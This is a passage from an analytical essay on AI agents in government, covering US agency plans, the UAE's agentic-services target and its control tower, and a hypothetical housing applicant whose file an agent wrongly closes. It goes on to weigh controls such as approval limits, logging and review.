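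Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. The NEH ruling does not confirm these predictions, because it concerned grants and rested on the Constitution and DOGE's lack of authority. An agency that checks an AI draft thoroughly and can support each choice should be able to defend the resulting decision as well as any other.

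Ascher accepts that language models could help officials review research or find weaknesses in a proposal. He would limit them to tasks where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. This limit is sensible, but it removes much of the promised speed. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, and verifying every factual claim in one would take an official far longer than 20 minutes.

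### Agents in government

The same department is considering AI agents for its work with motor carriers, the companies that operate trucks and buses. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* quotes Ankur Saini, a technology chief for several of the department's units, including the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. That agency does about 500,000 inspections a year, for around 7 million drivers, and thinks many fraudulent carriers escape them. An agent could start by requesting documents from a carrier and take over other low-risk tasks.

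For such uses, Saini said he saw no alternative to taking the human "out of the loop", because people would otherwise always limit the speed of the work. He also said that the government has to explain its decisions, and suggested giving agents only "benign decisions". The department had not deployed such a system when he spoke. In December 2025, an executive at its supplier Salesforce had said the department's use of agents was still in the planning stages, according to Nextgov's *Transportation planning to expand its use of agentic AI capabilities* (2025). Other federal officials at the conference were more cautious. One from the agency that runs Medicare said the agency would never replace humans, because its work is too complex.

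The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a much larger plan. In April 2026 its prime minister announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government would also assess ministers on how quickly they adopted the new system. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister, called the plan reckless. They argue that speed of adoption is the wrong measure for a government, and that when an agent's steps build on one another, the cause of a mistake can no longer be traced by the time anyone notices the harm.

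The federal agents launched so far are more modest. The first four, introduced in May, deal with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* mostly describes them as helping staff. Individual emirates have automated more. Abu Dhabi's online platform renews certain licences without a request from the holder, and Ajman announced in July that it had renewed a trade licence using an AI agent, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. These are local services, so they are weak evidence of progress towards the federal target.

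The target has also become vaguer. In late November, Gulf News' *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* described it as moving half of operations to models "supported by Agentic AI". A tool that helps a tax auditor check figures would fit this description but not meet the April promise of autonomous decision-making.

In Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said that about 30% of services were too risky for AI. He also said that agents could not make decisions affecting a person's livelihood, which he called "a red line". If the government enforces this limit, it should prevent several of the cases that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh fear, such as an agent freezing a mother's childcare benefits or pausing a widow's pension.

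However, Al Olama put some document renewals among the lower-risk services, and renewals can affect livelihoods. A shopkeeper whose trade licence expires may have to close. An AI agent that renews her licence only helps her, but if it cannot match her tenancy contract to its records and leaves the renewal unfinished, she may lose her income even though the agent never refused the renewal.

### An application that nobody refused

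Imagine a woman applies for housing support on 1 June and attaches her payslips for April and May. The rules require three months of payslips, so the agency's AI agent sends a message to her online account on 3 June, asking for the March payslip by 13 June. She emails a photo of it to the housing office on 10 June. The agent checks only the online account, so on 14 June it records that she has not replied. On 15 June it closes her file as incomplete and sends her a standard notice.

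Closing the file denied her the benefit. Until then, the office could still have paid her on the basis of her June application. Afterwards, she has to apply again and could lose the money for the weeks in between. The request on 3 June took nothing away from her, and an official who found the email on 14 June could have corrected the record without harm.

But the agent's mistake came a day before the closure, when it recorded no reply. It closes every file with that entry, so the entry decided the result. Requiring an official to approve the closure might not have helped. She would have seen a missing payslip and an expired deadline, and would have correctly applied the rule to a false entry. To protect the applicant, the official has to check the entry against the office's inbox.

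The agency might argue that closing a file is not a decision, since nobody assessed the woman's claim. That would be difficult to argue in Finland, where the law covers automated decisions that close a matter. Elsewhere in the EU, her lawyer could cite the SCHUFA judgment and argue that recording no reply was itself a decision, because closure always followed. The Commission's draft guidelines would have the linked steps assessed together, although the request for the payslip alone might look like a preparatory task under the AI Act.

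Whether DOT's document requests are benign or harmful depends on what happens when a carrier does not answer. If an inspector then telephones the carrier, the agent has only saved someone from writing a letter. If the carrier's registration is automatically suspended, the request was the first step towards a penalty, and labelling it low-risk would be misleading.

### Controls and the evidence for them

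The simplest control for the housing case is to limit which actions an agent may take alone. The agent could request documents, send reminders and extend deadlines, but only an official could close a file, refuse a claim or stop a payment. If the agent sends 20,000 requests a month and 3,000 get no reply, an official who spends five minutes checking for a reply before each closure would need 250 hours a month. Checking all 20,000 requests would take 1,667 hours, mostly spent on people who were not at risk of losing anything.

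Al Olama described a similar system of permissions and compared it to banks, where one employee prepares a transaction and another approves it. He gave no test results. Santoro would add limits that force a review or a temporary shutdown when a system's performance declines. According to WAM, a UAE guide from August 2026 also advises agencies to follow requests through to completion and tell people when they need to act. A reminder on 12 June might have prompted the woman to call the office, but the guide's advice is a design principle and doesn't show that reminders prevent wrongful closures.

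Of the controls on summaries, the specialists' check in the Home Office pilot has the clearest result. It removed the faulty 9%, but nobody measured how many faults the specialists missed. Links from each claim to its source have been tested less rigorously. Users of the policy search tool, which gave references, said it provided sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries, but this measures satisfaction, not whether anyone followed a reference and found a mistake. Links also cannot show what a summary leaves out. To find the omitted arrest, a caseworker would need something like a transcript that highlights every passage the summary did not use.

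Alternatively, the caseworker could read the transcript before the summary appears. She would then know about both arrests and could notice that the summary omitted one. This could use up much of the 23 minutes saved, although the summary might still be useful when she returns to the case weeks later. The Home Office did not report any test of reading order. It could run one on old cases by removing an important fact from each summary, randomly assigning caseworkers to read the transcript before or after the summary, and counting how many notice the omission.

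Logs are used mainly after something has gone wrong. The UAE requires every federal AI agent to connect to a central "control tower" that records its actions, and says people and AI systems audit these records continuously. A complete log could answer the objection that nobody can trace a mistake through an agent's steps. DOGE's saved questions to ChatGPT became strong evidence in court, but only after the judge ordered the government to hand over more documents. The public evidence does not yet show how often the UAE's audits find mistakes or how quickly officials correct them.

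The housing applicant would also need the log to record where the agent had looked for her reply. An entry such as "no reply in online account; email not checked" would reveal the agent's mistake, which a bare "no reply" would only repeat. The agency could print the detailed entry in the closure notice, so she could see what had gone wrong and send the payslip again without first requesting her file.
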